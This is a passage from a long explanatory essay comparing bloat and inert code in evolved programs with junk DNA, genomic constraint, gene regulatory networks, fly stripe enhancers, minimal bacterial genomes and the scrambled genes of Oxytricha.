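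On the mathematical problems, the number of numerical constants grew faster than the code, to 1.70 times the starting number. Adjusting constants was also the most common kind of edit. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their constants with a standard optimizer, using only 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. Someone could follow every line of such a program without understanding why one value of a constant works better than another.

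They also found that about 30 percent of the lines added during a typical run were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. Adding these lines again wastes computing time but does not necessarily make the final program harder to read.

Other researchers report more growth. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein and Kotthoff, 2025) found that language models tend to write more complex code as prompting continues, and that the added complexity sometimes makes the algorithm perform worse. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) compares the models' overly long code to bloat in genetic programming, and reports that controlling this bloat made the evolved code easier to interpret and the search more effective.

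In *DiSciPLE*, Mall, Phoo and colleagues (2025) evolved Python programs that estimate quantities such as population density from satellite images. A language model did the crossover and mutation, but the programs still became large and redundant, so they simplify each one before it joins the population. They first delete everything that the program's return statement does not depend on, much as Brameier and Banzhaf's backward pass does. Each program returns a list of measurements, which the system combines in a weighted sum, so they also drop any measurement whose weight is less than about 5 percent of the largest, and then repeat the first step. Dropping measurements makes the simplification approximate, because it can change the program's predictions slightly, but the weights indicate roughly how much each deletion matters.

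The simplified programs are short and use familiar operations. But they also call a neural network to recognize things in the images, and the Python code does not show how that network reaches its answers.

Counting lines is a crude way to measure readability. *InferenceEvolve* (2026) instead measures a program's conceptual complexity by the length of a written description. Three language models each wrote a paragraph, in the form of a scientific paper's methods section, for each of 172 programs for estimating cause and effect, most of them evolved. The length of a description is closer to what a reader cares about, since a long program may carry out a simple idea. However, it does not show whether the description is correct. A paragraph describing the evolved search program as ordinary binary search would be short and clear, but it would omit the line INDEX = M1, without which the program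 sometimes returns the wrong item.

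## How much of a genome does anything?

Lenski and his colleagues found which of an Avida organism's 60 instructions mattered by disabling each one in turn. Biologists cannot do this for each of the roughly 3 billion bases (the chemical letters of DNA) in the human genome, so they infer from indirect evidence how much of it matters. Their estimates range from about 3 percent to more than 80 percent, largely because they disagree about what it means for a base to matter.

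### What the genome contains

The best-understood part of the genome is the genes for proteins. The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, counted 20,687 of them, but the stretches that code for proteins take up only 1.22 percent of the genome. Whole genes cover about 40 percent, because a typical gene is mostly introns. A biological intron is a stretch that the cell copies into RNA with the rest of the gene and then cuts out, so it differs from an intron in an evolved program.

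Some of the remaining DNA has well-established uses. *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014) lists genes for RNA molecules that the cell uses directly, regions that control when genes are active, starting points for copying DNA, and repeats that form structural parts of chromosomes.

Nearly half of the human genome comes from transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Most of these copies decayed long ago and no longer move. According to *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (2022), these elements are unlikely to serve the organism and are products of selfish DNA, which spreads because it is good at getting copied.

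*Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) notes that the largest flowering plant genomes are about a thousand times the size of the smallest, and that lungfish have far more DNA than humans. This suggests that not all of this DNA is useful, since one might otherwise expect more complex organisms to need more of it. Biologists call DNA that neither helps nor harms the organism "junk DNA".

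### The 80 percent claim

ENCODE (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements) is a large project to map biochemical activity across the genome. Its 2012 paper drew on 1,640 datasets from 147 types of cell. The consortium called a stretch of DNA functional if it encoded a product, such as a protein, or displayed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a protein attached to it. One event in one type of cell was enough. The share of the genome that qualifies depends heavily on which signatures count:

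| Evidence | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any of the signatures | 80.4% |
| Copied into RNA | 62% |
| Chemical marks on the proteins that package the DNA | 56.1% |
| Any signature except RNA and the broad packaging marks | 44.2% |
| Accessible to regulatory proteins, or bound by one | 19.4% |
| A protein's binding motif or its footprint on the DNA | 8.5% |

Ewan Birney, one of the project's leaders, told Discover that the 80 percent would probably rise to 100 once researchers had examined every cell type, and that the metaphor of junk wasn't very useful.

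Critics replied that the consortium had confused two meanings of "function". *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (2015) separates what a stretch of DNA does (its causal role) from the effect that explains why it exists (its selected effect). For example, a pedestrian hit by a car dents the hood, but that effect doesn't explain why pedestrians exist.

In *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013) pointed out that selection appeared to conserve less than 10 percent of the human genome. ENCODE had claimed that 80 percent was functional. They argued that this implied at least 70 percent of the genome could keep its functions indefinitely without selection, even though mutations eventually ruin any function that selection does not maintain.

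Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, estimate that perhaps 90 percent of the genome does not contribute to fitness in any way that depends on its sequence, and possibly not at all, though it may be biochemically active. DNA that mattered only for its bulk, for instance by affecting the size of the cell, could change its sequence freely without harm.

In *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, Mattick and Dinger (2013) defended ENCODE by challenging the conservation estimates. They called the estimates circular because researchers judge conservation against DNA from transposable elements and assume that this DNA is useless. They also argued that regulatory DNA can change much more freely than protein-coding DNA and still work.

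ENCODE has since tightened its wording. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) requires a biochemical activity to have a mechanistic role in regulation. The dispute continues, and *Genomic indicators of gene function* (2026) treats junk as the null hypothesis, so anyone who claims a function has to demonstrate it.

### Counting the mutations that are missing

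If mutations at a position in the genome usually harm their carriers, selection removes most of those mutations, so related species still have the same base there after tens of millions of years. Biologists call such a position constrained.

Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looked for stretches of DNA without insertions or deletions. They aligned the genomes of two species and measured the distances between neighbouring insertions or deletions. Where selection has no effect, these distances follow a predictable distribution in which long stretches are rare. Real genomes have far more long stretches than this distribution predicts, presumably because selection removed the insertions and deletions that would have interrupted them.

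For each excess gap of length x, they counted x − 2K bases as constrained, where K is the average distance between changes in unconstrained DNA. They subtracted 2K because a gap usually extends about K bases past the constrained stretch on each side. If K were 50, a gap of 400 bases would count as 300 constrained bases.

This method found about 111 million constrained bases shared by humans and horses, 101 million shared with dogs, and 69 million shared with mice. Mouse DNA differs the most from human DNA, so the figures suggest that useful stretches come and go over time. Rands and colleagues modelled the shared amount as

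shared(d) = a × e^(−b × d)

where a is the amount constrained today, b is the rate of turnover, and d is the number of substitutions per unconstrained base that separate the two species. For noncoding DNA, b is about 2.48. At the human–mouse distance of 0.627, the model predicts that only 21 percent of constrained noncoding DNA is still shared. For protein-coding DNA, b is about 0.24, and the shared portion is 86 percent.

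Setting d to zero gives the amount constrained in humans today, including DNA that became useful recently. Rands and colleagues estimated it at 253 million bases, or 8.2 percent of the genome, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.1 to 9.2 percent. This extrapolation assumes that the total amount of useful DNA has stayed constant.

The estimate allows for the rapid change that Mattick and Dinger emphasized and is still about a tenth of ENCODE's. The circularity objection is also weaker here, because the baseline comes from the spacing of changes across the genome. Rands and colleagues did use old transposable elements to measure the distance between species, but gene mutations that don't change the protein gave similar distances.

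The Zoonomia project compared many more species. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, aligned 240 genomes and scored each human base by whether it had changed less often than expected. They compared these scores with those of old transposable elements and concluded that at least 332 million bases, or 10.7 percent of the genome, are constrained. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports the same number of bases as 11.6 percent because he divides by a smaller total.

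Mattick and Dinger's circularity argument applies more directly to this method. If some of the old elements are useful, the estimate is too low. But it would approach 80 percent only if most of them were useful, and Rands and colleagues found that nearly all of them gain and lose bases as unconstrained DNA should.

Christmas and colleagues could individually identify only 101 million constrained bases. About 80 percent of these are outside protein-coding DNA, and half have no functional annotation in ENCODE's resource. Activity is therefore a poor guide to constraint, since much active DNA is unconstrained and much constrained DNA has no known activity.

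They also checked 15.6 million sites where regulatory proteins bind and found that 88 percent were not conserved. Ponting concludes that binding rarely regulates a gene. Regulatory DNA turns over quickly, so some of these sites may matter in humans alone. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (2023) describes regulatory elements that are constrained only in primates, and human genetic data suggest that selection still acts on them. But Rands and colleagues allowed for turnover and still found constraint in only 19 percent of the DNA in ENCODE's binding regions.

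### DNA that never evolved

Regulatory proteins recognize short DNA motifs, which can occur by chance. In a random sequence as long as the human genome, a particular eight-base motif would appear about 90,000 times, counting both strands. Some proteins will bind there whether or not the binding does anything useful. To learn how much activity to expect from chance alone, researchers need to test DNA with no evolutionary history as a control.

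In 2018, Avihu Yona, Eric Alm and Jeff Gore ran such a test in the bacterium *E. coli*. They took the genes for digesting lactose and replaced their promoter, the stretch where the cell starts copying DNA into RNA, with random sequences of about 100 bases. About 10 percent of the random sequences worked as promoters immediately, and about 60 percent needed only one mutation to work as well as the original. So a sequence needs little or no evolutionary history to work as a promoter in a bacterium.

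Mammalian cells seem to be more selective. In 2013, Michael White and colleagues attached short DNA sequences to a reporter gene, whose output is easy to measure, and tested them in living mouse retinas. Sequences that the protein Crx binds in the genome switched the reporter on strongly. Sequences with just as many Crx motifs that Crx does not bind in the genome did not raise the reporter's output above background, so a motif alone is weak evidence even of activity.

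The largest test put the same foreign DNA into two very different organisms. In *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states* (2024), Camellato, Brosh and colleagues built a reversed copy of a stretch of about 101,000 human bases containing the gene *HPRT1*. Reversing the order of the bases destroys the gene and its control regions but preserves the proportions of the four bases and the pattern of repeats.

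In yeast, the reversed DNA was active along its whole length. The cells copied it into RNA about as much as their own gene-packed genome, and it had roughly three times as many starting points for copying as an average stretch of yeast DNA. Camellato and colleagues inserted a gene for making histidine, a nutrient, at four such starting points in the reversed DNA and four in the original human DNA. All eight produced enough RNA for the yeast to grow without added histidine. DNA that selection has never shaped can therefore be active enough to run a useful gene.

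In mouse embryonic stem cells, the original human gene worked normally, but the reversed DNA was silent. It yielded zero to four fragments of RNA, compared with 10 to 30 in typical gene-free stretches of mouse DNA of similar length. It also carried a repressive chemical mark that tends to form where the base C is often followed by G, and reversal had made such pairs nearly four times as common. When Camellato and colleagues built another version without any of these pairs, the mark disappeared but the DNA remained silent.

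This result complicates the critics' case. If mouse cells don't copy arbitrary DNA into RNA, something must explain why they copy so much of their own genome, and Camellato and colleagues suggest that transcription well above the level they measured may be functional. But the genome's history could also explain it. Cells copy introns because introns are inside genes, and many transposable elements brought their own promoters. Camellato and colleagues tested one sequence in one type of mouse cell, and they cite experiments in fruit fly embryos in which short random sequences did switch genes on.

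### Why selection leaves inert DNA alone

In *The Philosophical Approach*, a 2015 interview, Ford Doolittle complained that many genomicists assume every base is there for a reason. That would require selection to be extremely sensitive. Copying useless DNA takes energy, so deleting it should give an organism a slight advantage. But chance also affects which organisms leave offspring, and the resulting random changes, called drift, are larger in small populations. Selection has little effect on a mutation unless its benefit or harm exceeds roughly 1/N, where N is the effective population size. This is the size of an idealized population with as much drift as the real one, and it is usually far smaller than the actual number of individuals.

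A standard result in population genetics gives the chance that a mutation spreads to the whole population, relative to a neutral one:

R = x / (1 − e^(−x)), where x = 2 × C × s

Here s is the mutation's effect on fitness, positive or negative, and C is the effective number of genome copies, which is N for bacteria and 2N for mammals because each mammal carries two copies. Suppose that 1,000 bases of inert DNA reduce fitness by one part in a million. With typical rough values of N:

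| | Bacterium | Mammal |
|---|---|---|
| Effective population size, N | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Threshold, 1/N | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |
| x for deleting the 1,000 bases | 200 | 0.04 |
| R for the deletion | 200 | 1.02 |
| R for inserting 1,000 such bases | practically 0 | 0.98 |

In the bacterium, the deletion is 200 times as likely to spread as a neutral mutation, and the insertion has practically no chance of spreading. In the mammal, both behave almost exactly like neutral mutations. If the fitness loss is proportional to length, selection starts to act on inert DNA at about 10 bases in the bacterium and about 100,000 in the mammal. The assumed fitness loss is only illustrative. The real loss per base is probably smaller in mammals, because their much larger cells use a smaller share of their energy on each base, which would widen the difference.

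Much of the inert DNA in a mammalian genome comes from transposable elements, which insert new copies of themselves. The genome can keep these copies because selection in a small population is weak and removes them only if they do noticeable harm.

### Junk DNA and bloated programs

Evolved programs also accumulate inert code, but for partly different reasons. Crossover typically makes only one cut per child, however large the program tree is, so padding makes the cut less likely to hit working code. Copying errors in DNA occur at a certain rate per base. Doubling a genome's length with padding therefore roughly doubles the total number of errors and leaves the number in its genes about the same. Crossover in animals also normally swaps matching stretches of paired chromosomes, whereas a program tree can receive any subtree at any point. Junk DNA therefore provides little of the protection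 that helps padding spread in program trees.

Langdon's trees also contain nothing like a transposable element, which can multiply within a genome even if it slightly harms the organism. An inert subtree cannot copy itself elsewhere in the same program. Langdon's runs also did not penalize a program for its length until it reached the size limit, whereas every extra base in a genome puts some burden on the cell.

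Constant outputs reveal the dead code in the multiplexer trees, but activity doesn't distinguish junk DNA from functional DNA, because junk may still bind proteins and produce RNA. Comparing species works better because evolution has in effect run a very long pruning experiment. Mutations have altered nearly every base at some time, and selection has removed the changes that did enough harm. This method can't detect effects too small for selection to overcome drift.

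Constraint shows where the important bases are, but not what they do. Ponting counts more than 400,000 unexplained conserved stretches outside protein-coding DNA, with a median length of 20 bases.

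## Why are gene regulatory networks so roundabout, and how far have they been read?

Many of the genome's important bases outside protein-coding DNA belong to enhancers, stretches of DNA that bind regulatory proteins and so control when and where a gene is active. The genes for these proteins have enhancers of their own, so genes switch one another on and off in a large gene regulatory network. Biologists have studied a few small parts of these networks closely. One of the best known produces seven stripes in a fruit-fly embryo.

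### Seven stripes from five enhancers

About three hours into a fruit fly's development, the gene *even-skipped* becomes active in seven evenly spaced stripes around the embryo. The stripes help divide the body into 14 segments.

Geneticists began to find mutations that affected only one of the fly's seven stripes, as Pacific Standard's *Eye on the Fly* recounts. Many biologists had expected a single repeating mechanism, which is what an engineer who wanted seven similar stripes would probably design. A fault in such a mechanism should disturb the whole pattern. Alan Turing had shown in 1952 that two interacting chemicals that spread at different speeds can form a regular pattern without outside guidance, and Hans Meinhardt later built models of this kind for fly segments.

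The early stripes have five separate enhancers. Stripes 1, 2 and 5 have one each, stripes 3 and 7 share one, and stripes 4 and 6 share another. Each enhancer responds to the mixture of regulatory proteins found where its stripe or stripes form. Levine (2013) recalls in *Computing away the magic?* that Akam (1989) complained about this arrangement in *Making stripes inelegantly*.

The ancestors of fruit flies probably had a periodic mechanism for making segments. Flour beetles make most of their segments one after another from the tail end, using a molecular clock that sends waves of gene activity through the tissue. Fruit flies lay out nearly all of theirs at once. According to *A damped oscillator imposes temporal order on posterior gap gene expression*, the evidence strongly suggests that the beetles' method is older. *Evidence for the temporal regulation of insect segmentation by a conserved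 sequence* describes the flies' stripe enhancers as a "bespoke" set that lays out the segments quickly.

Fruit flies also have "zebra enhancers", each of which drives all seven stripes of a gene's expression. They act after the stripes have formed, and biologists have assumed they stabilize the pattern. *Patterning with clocks and genetic cascades* suggests they began as parts of the ancestral clock. If so, the fly has kept a periodic mechanism but uses it only after five other enhancers have produced the stripes.

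### How the embryo positions stripe 2

Four regulatory proteins do most of the work of placing the second stripe. Bicoid and Hunchback activate the enhancer, and could do so anywhere in the front half of the embryo. Giant and Krüppel repress it on either side of the stripe:

| Position | Bicoid and Hunchback | Giant | Krüppel | Stripe 2 enhancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just in front of the stripe | present | high | low | off |
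| At the stripe | present | low | low | on |
| Just behind the stripe | present | low | high | off |

Roughly, the enhancer is on where there is Bicoid AND Hunchback AND NOT Giant AND NOT Krüppel. This formula correctly predicts that the stripe extends too far back in mutant embryos without Krüppel.

The real proteins vary gradually in concentration, so a fuller account has to explain how the enhancer produces a stripe with sharp edges. Levine discusses a 2013 study by Garth Ilsley, Nicholas Luscombe and others, whose models produced the stripe by simply adding up the activating and repressing effects. The models did not need biologists' earlier assumption that proteins bound next to each other strengthen each other's effects. They fitted better if Bicoid also acted as a repressor at high concentrations, which would explain why *even-skipped* is silent at the front tip of the embryo. Levine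 points out that nobody knew how the enhancer determines whether Bicoid activates or represses.

When Ludwig, Palsson and colleagues deleted the core of the enhancer, the second stripe still appeared at about 20 percent of normal strength, and they did not know what was driving it (*Functional Evolution of a cis-Regulatory Module*, 2005).

Biologists have also revised their account of what the stripes do next. The protein Even-skipped is necessary for the 14 stripes of another gene, *engrailed*, which mark the segment boundaries. According to *Dynamic patterning by the Drosophila pair-rule network reconciles long-germ and short-germ segmentation*, biologists first thought Even-skipped switched *engrailed* on directly, but later found that it represses several other genes that repress *engrailed*. They still assumed that the varying amount of Even-skipped within each stripe acted as a template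 for *engrailed*, an assumption the paper's model challenges.

### The same stripe from different DNA

*Even-skipped* makes nearly identical stripes in related fly species, but the DNA of the stripe 2 enhancer differs a good deal between them. In *Drosophila melanogaster*, the common laboratory species, the enhancer has 18 known binding sites for five proteins (the four above and Sloppy-paired). Only three of the 18 sites are unchanged in *D. pseudoobscura*, whose ancestors split off 40 to 60 million years ago. Two are missing, and the enhancer is nearly 25 percent longer.

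In 2000, Ludwig's group cut the enhancers of these two species in half and joined the front half of each to the back half of the other. Both original enhancers produced a normal stripe in *D. melanogaster* embryos, but neither hybrid did. The differences between the enhancers therefore affect how they work, but within each enhancer, changes in one half compensate for changes in the other.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a normal stripe needs a total activation of 10. One species gets 7 from the front half of the enhancer and 3 from the back, while the other gets 4 and 6. Both total 10, but the hybrids total 13 and 7.

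For the 2005 experiment, Ludwig and colleagues bred *D. melanogaster* flies without a working stripe 2 enhancer, which is lethal, and tried to rescue them with the enhancers of four species:

| Source of the enhancer | Split from *D. melanogaster* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *D. melanogaster* | – | about 34 percent survive to adulthood with two copies |
| *D. yakuba* | 10–12 million years ago | many survive with two copies, far fewer with one |
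| *D. erecta* | 10–12 million years ago | none survive |
| *D. pseudoobscura* | 40–60 million years ago | survival as good as with the *D. melanogaster* enhancer |

The 34 percent is about the same as other researchers had achieved with a complete copy of the *even-skipped* region. Unexpectedly, the enhancer from *D. erecta*, a close relative, was too weak to keep the flies alive. The group had not seen this weakness in an earlier test, when they attached each enhancer to a reporter gene and all four produced indistinguishable patterns. Predicting the results from sequence similarity would have swapped the last two rows.

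Studying an enhancer in isolation can also mislead. López-Rivera, Foster Rhoades and colleagues (2020), in *A Mutation in the Drosophila melanogaster eve Stripe 2 Minimal Enhancer*, deleted one of the enhancer's binding sites for the repressor Giant. In a reporter with only the enhancer's 484-base core, the stripe became stronger and spread towards the head, as expected. The deletion made almost no difference in a reporter with 314 more bases of the surrounding DNA, and it had no significant effect in the fly's own genome. Another Giant site in the surrounding DNA partly explained why the deletion had so little effect there.

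Single knockouts in Avida pose the same difficulty, because removing one of two interchangeable instructions changes nothing. The isolated enhancer shows that Giant can act through the deleted site, but anyone who studied only that enhancer would overestimate how much the fly depends on the site.

Even comparisons across species can suggest rules that don't exist. Binding sites in fly enhancers tend to be clustered, and the clustered sites seem to be the best conserved. Many biologists took this as evidence that proteins bound at neighbouring sites must touch. Lusk and Eisen (2010), in *Evolutionary Mirages*, simulated enhancers that only had to keep a minimum number of binding sites, in any arrangement. Clusters still accumulated, and looked as though selection were preserving them.

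### Drift in the wiring

Biologists call this kind of change developmental system drift, in which a trait stays the same over evolutionary time while the genetic mechanism behind it changes. John True and Eric Haag introduced the term in 2001. *Understanding developmental system drift* distinguishes it from genetic drift, which need not involve a conserved trait, and treats it as an open question whether developmental system drift is neutral or adaptive.

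In yeast, this kind of drift has replaced an activator with a repressor. Yeast cells have two mating types, called a and α, and only a cells should switch on the a-specific genes. *Evolution of Alternative Transcriptional Circuits with Identical Logic* (Tsong, Tuch and colleagues, 2006) compared how two species do this. In *Candida albicans*, a cells make a protein called a2 that switches these genes on. Baker's yeast has no a2. Its a-specific genes are on by default, and α cells make a protein called α2 that switches them off.

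Moving directly from one system to the other looks dangerous, since losing a2 too early would leave the genes off and make the cell unable to mate. A gene that responds to both proteins makes the change safe:

| Rule for switching on the genes | a cell (has a2, no α2) | α cell (has α2, no a2) |
|---|---|---|
| a2 | on | off |
| a2 AND NOT α2 | on | off |
| NOT α2 | on | off |

All three rules give the same result in both types of cell, so selection on mating would not distinguish between them. *Protein modularity, cooperative binding, and hybrid regulatory states underlie transcriptional network diversification* (Baker, Booth and colleagues, 2012) confirmed that activation was the ancestral method and traced how it changed. Among other things, the binding sequence for one protein turned into a binding sequence for the other.

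Baker's yeast uses a repressor here because of the species' history, not because the task requires one; an activator does the job equally well. *Making Sense of Transcription Networks* (Sorrells and Johnson, 2015) extends this point to whole networks. It questions the common assumption that their many overlapping and apparently redundant connections are optimal solutions, and argues that evolution may produce tangled networks by default. One proposed mechanism is constructive neutral evolution, in which harmless additions can become indispensable.

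A connection in a gene network can be conserved for a long time even if other connections could do its job. *System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development* (van der Jagt, Oud and Vroomans, 2026) simulated the evolution of the gene networks that control stem cells in plants. Some connections became essential and then lasted for thousands of generations. The simulated plants could still eventually lose them after other parts of the network changed to compensate, and some of the new connections then became essential too.

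### The comparison with Thompson's circuit

*Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* (2015), a perspective article in Genome Research, reproduces two of Thompson's diagrams, the full evolved circuit and the pruned version with its grey cells. It uses the circuit to challenge the idea that cells consist of separate regulatory modules that biologists can study one at a time and then connect. Engineers build electronics from such modules, but Thompson's experiment showed that evolved electronics need not have them. The article argues that the same may be true of animals.

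Biologists thought that a gene called *elt-2* was the master regulator of the gut in the worm *C. elegans*, but worms without it still form something like a gut. Removing the similar gene *elt-7* as well does far more damage, yet even these worms have patches of normal-looking gut cells.

The article also suggests that traits like height are built mostly from gene variants with small effects, which it compares to Thompson's "little gray squares". Height is highly heritable, but the 180 variants known in 2010 accounted for only about 12.5 percent of the genetic differences in height. Later work supports the claim that there are many small effects. In 2022, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues used data from 5.4 million people to identify about 12,000 variants associated with height, which together account for about 40 percent of the variation among people of European ancestry.

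The comparison has limits. The article discusses only Thompson's first analysis and says it was hard to tell how the circuit worked, but Thompson and Layzell later explained most of it, including the grey cells. Those cells also had no wired connection to the output, whereas a height variant may act through ordinary gene regulation and just have a small effect. Thousands of small effects that mostly add together make a trait tedious but feasible to analyse, since researchers can find more of them with a larger study.

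In the article, the biophysicist Rob Phillips objects that many fields look messy until decades of careful work bring order to them. His group found that a single principle could explain how regulatory proteins control certain genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. The article leaves open whether this will also work for animals.

### A network that researchers could simulate

The best evidence that biologists can read a whole section of an animal's network comes from the sea urchin. Eric Davidson's group at Caltech spent years mapping the genes that control its early development, largely by blocking one gene at a time and measuring how the others responded.

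The network also contains double negatives. The genes that start the sea urchin's skeleton could be active almost anywhere in the early embryo, but the protein HesC represses them. In the few cells that will build the skeleton, another protein, Pmar1, represses the gene for HesC, so the skeleton genes are on wherever Pmar1 is present. An engineer might have had Pmar1 switch them on directly, but the double negative also keeps them off everywhere else.

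Peter, Faure and Davidson (2012), in *Predictive Computation of Genomic Logic Processing Functions in Embryonic Development*, turned the map into a simulation of about 50 genes. Each gene is either on or off, and a logical rule determines which. For example, a gene might switch on if one regulator is present and another is absent. The simulation also includes how long one gene takes to affect the next, and which cells touch each other and can exchange signals.

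The simulation computed the state of each gene in four regions of the embryo, every hour for the first 30 hours of development. Its results matched nearly all the patterns the group had observed. It also reproduced the results of experiments in which researchers had blocked genes or rearranged cells, which is a harder test because a list of normal patterns would not be enough to predict those results.

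This is an explanation as well as a prediction, since a reader can follow the rules from gene to gene and see why a given gene is on. But the group obtained the rules from experiments on living embryos, so the result does not show that anyone could have worked them out from the DNA alone. The simulation also covers only about a day of development in a fairly simple animal.

### Predicting activity from sequence

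Another approach is to train a computer model to predict a gene's activity from its DNA sequence. De Boer, Vaishnav and colleagues (2020), in *Deciphering Eukaryotic Gene-Regulatory Logic with 100 Million Random Promoters*, put random stretches of 80 bases in front of a reporter gene in yeast and measured the gene's activity with more than 100 million of them. Their models explained about 94 percent of the variation in activity among random sequences not used in training, and about 89 percent among fragments of the yeast's own promoters.

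There are about 1.5 × 10^48 possible sequences of 80 bases, so 100 million is a tiny sample. If a promoter's output depended on large, patternless combinations of bases, no model could have learned to predict it from so few examples. Most of the output must therefore come from simpler effects. De Boer and colleagues found many weak effects that depended on details such as the position and orientation of each binding site.

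Earlier models had parts a reader could interpret, such as the strength of each regulatory protein. Rafi, Nogina and colleagues (2024) describe a later contest that favored accuracy in *A Community Effort to Optimize Sequence-Based Deep Learning Models of Gene Regulation*. Teams trained their models on about 6.7 million random yeast promoters. The best entries were all neural networks, with quite different designs. They also did well on fly and human data when trained on it.

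Human genes are harder because their enhancers can be a million bases away or more, according to Levine. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind introduced in June 2025, takes in up to a million bases at once and predicts thousands of measurements, such as how much RNA a gene produces in a particular tissue. DeepMind reported that the model matched or beat the best earlier models in 24 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of DNA variants, but this is little evidence of how accurate any of the models is.

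DeepMind also acknowledged that AlphaGenome still had trouble with enhancers more than 100,000 bases away and with patterns specific to particular cell types, and that it had not tested the model on individual people's complete genomes. Earlier models had failed on individual genomes. Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023) compared these models' predictions with measurements from several hundred people. The models were good at telling active genes from inactive ones, but for many genes they predicted more activity in whichever of two people had less.

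Even accurate prediction would not amount to explanation. The rule for stripe 2 explains which proteins act on the enhancer and why the stripe ends where it does. A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers may predict activity better without explaining it, which leaves researchers with a second system they have not yet understood. But the network is much easier to experiment on. A researcher can change every base in turn, get the predicted effects within minutes, and then test the most interesting changes in living cells.

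### The smallest genome still has unexplained genes

Much of the difficulty so far comes from the size of the networks, so it helps to look at the smallest cell that researchers have made. In *Design and Synthesis of a Minimal Bacterial Genome*, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016) removed genes from a bacterium until it had almost none left that it could do without. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes, compared with several thousand in *E. coli*.

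The researchers built this genome, the genome of the simplest known self-replicating cell, and knew every base of it, but they could not say exactly what 149 of its genes did, nearly a third of the total. For some of these genes they knew a general type of activity, such as carrying a substance across the membrane, but not which substance. For the others they knew only that the cell died or grew badly without them.

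The number has fallen since. By 2019, when Breuer, Earnest and colleagues published a metabolic model of a slightly larger version, JCVI-syn3A, about 90 of that version's 493 genes were still unexplained. Much of the progress came from comparing the genes with better-known ones in other species and working out which chemical reactions the cell must be able to perform.

The larger version exists because cells of the original grew into irregular shapes and sizes. In *Genetic Requirements for Cell Division in a Genomically Minimal Cell*, Pelletier, Sun and colleagues (2021) found that restoring 19 genes made the cells look normal, and that seven of these were needed together. Two of the seven were already known to take part in cell division, but the other five were an enzyme that acts on an unknown substance and four membrane proteins of unknown function. Finding the genes a process requires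 can therefore be much quicker than finding out what they do. But the number of unexplained genes fell from 149 to about 90 in three years, which suggests that these genes had not been studied and gives no sign that their functions can't be found.

### Testing the methods on a known machine

When biologists fail to understand a system, the fault may lie in their methods rather than in the system. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this on a chip that people already understood completely, the MOS 6502, which has about 3,500 transistors and was used in early home computers. They recorded every transistor in a simulation of the chip while it ran three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall), then analysed the recordings as neuroscientists would analyse a brain.

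They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors perform basic operations, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter in only one of the three tests, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

Other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors correlated with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although those transistors have no direct role in brightness. A statistical method for finding patterns in the whole chip's activity picked out the clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory, but Jonas and Kording could recognize these only because they already knew the chip. None of the methods revealed that the processor is organized into registers that hold numbers,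 a unit that does arithmetic, and circuits that decode instructions.

Engineers designed the 6502 in modules and documented it, so neither evolution nor concealment explains the failure. Jonas and Kording also had more complete data than any neuroscientist has about a brain. Their result does not show that every method would fail on the same data. They tested behaviour with only three games, and a game is a very long and complicated program. They could probably have found the arithmetic unit fairly quickly by running single instructions on chosen numbers and comparing the transistors' activity before and after each one. Thompson and Layzell made a similar change when they tested their circuit with single pulses instead of tones.

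## Does any genome contain something like an encrypted message?

Most cells use the DNA of their genes unchanged, but a few organisms have to rewrite the genes or their RNA copies first. These genes look more like coded messages than anything in a fly or a sea urchin. In *Oxytricha trifallax*, a single-celled pond organism, thousands of genes are stored in pieces in the wrong order. In trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, the RNA copies of some genes don't encode a working protein until the cell has added hundreds of letters to them.

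### Genes in the wrong order

*Oxytricha* has two kinds of nucleus. The small one holds the germline genome, which the cell passes on when it mates and otherwise hardly uses. The large one holds the working genome, about 16,000 tiny chromosomes that mostly carry one gene each. After mating, the old large nucleus breaks down and the cell builds a new one from a copy of the germline genome. It deletes more than 90 percent of that DNA and joins the rest together.

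Feng, Neme and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative genomics reveals insight into the evolutionary origin of massively scrambled genomes*, count 3,613 scrambled genes, 15.6 percent of the total, whose pieces lie out of order or back to front. One gene, for a protein of the dynein family, has 195 scrambled junctions. When Laura Landweber's laboratory published the germline genome in 2014, Princeton University's *In one of nature's innovations, a single cell smashes and rebuilds its own genome* reported that the cell builds each gene from one to 245 pieces. The University of South Florida, whose mathematicians study these rearrangements, puts the number of pieces in the whole genome at over 225,000. Pieces of different genes also interleave. Braun, Nabergall and colleagues (2018), in *Russian Doll Genes and Complex Chromosome Rearrangements in Oxytricha trifallax*, describe genes nested inside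 one another and call such stretches of germline DNA "encrypted".

An invented gene of 21 bases shows how unscrambling works. The dots stand for DNA that the cell deletes:

```
ACCGGTCTGA ....... ATGCATTC ....... GGTATCGAA
piece 3            piece 1          piece 2, inverted
```

Piece 2 is inverted, so its proper text is on the opposite strand, which runs the other way and has T for A, G for C, and vice versa. Read from that strand, the piece is TTCGATACC. Each piece now ends with a short sequence that also begins the next one. Biologists call these repeats pointers, and the finished gene keeps one copy of each:

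```
ATGCATTC
     TTCGATACC
           ACCGGTCTGA
ATGCATTCGATACCGGTCTGA
```

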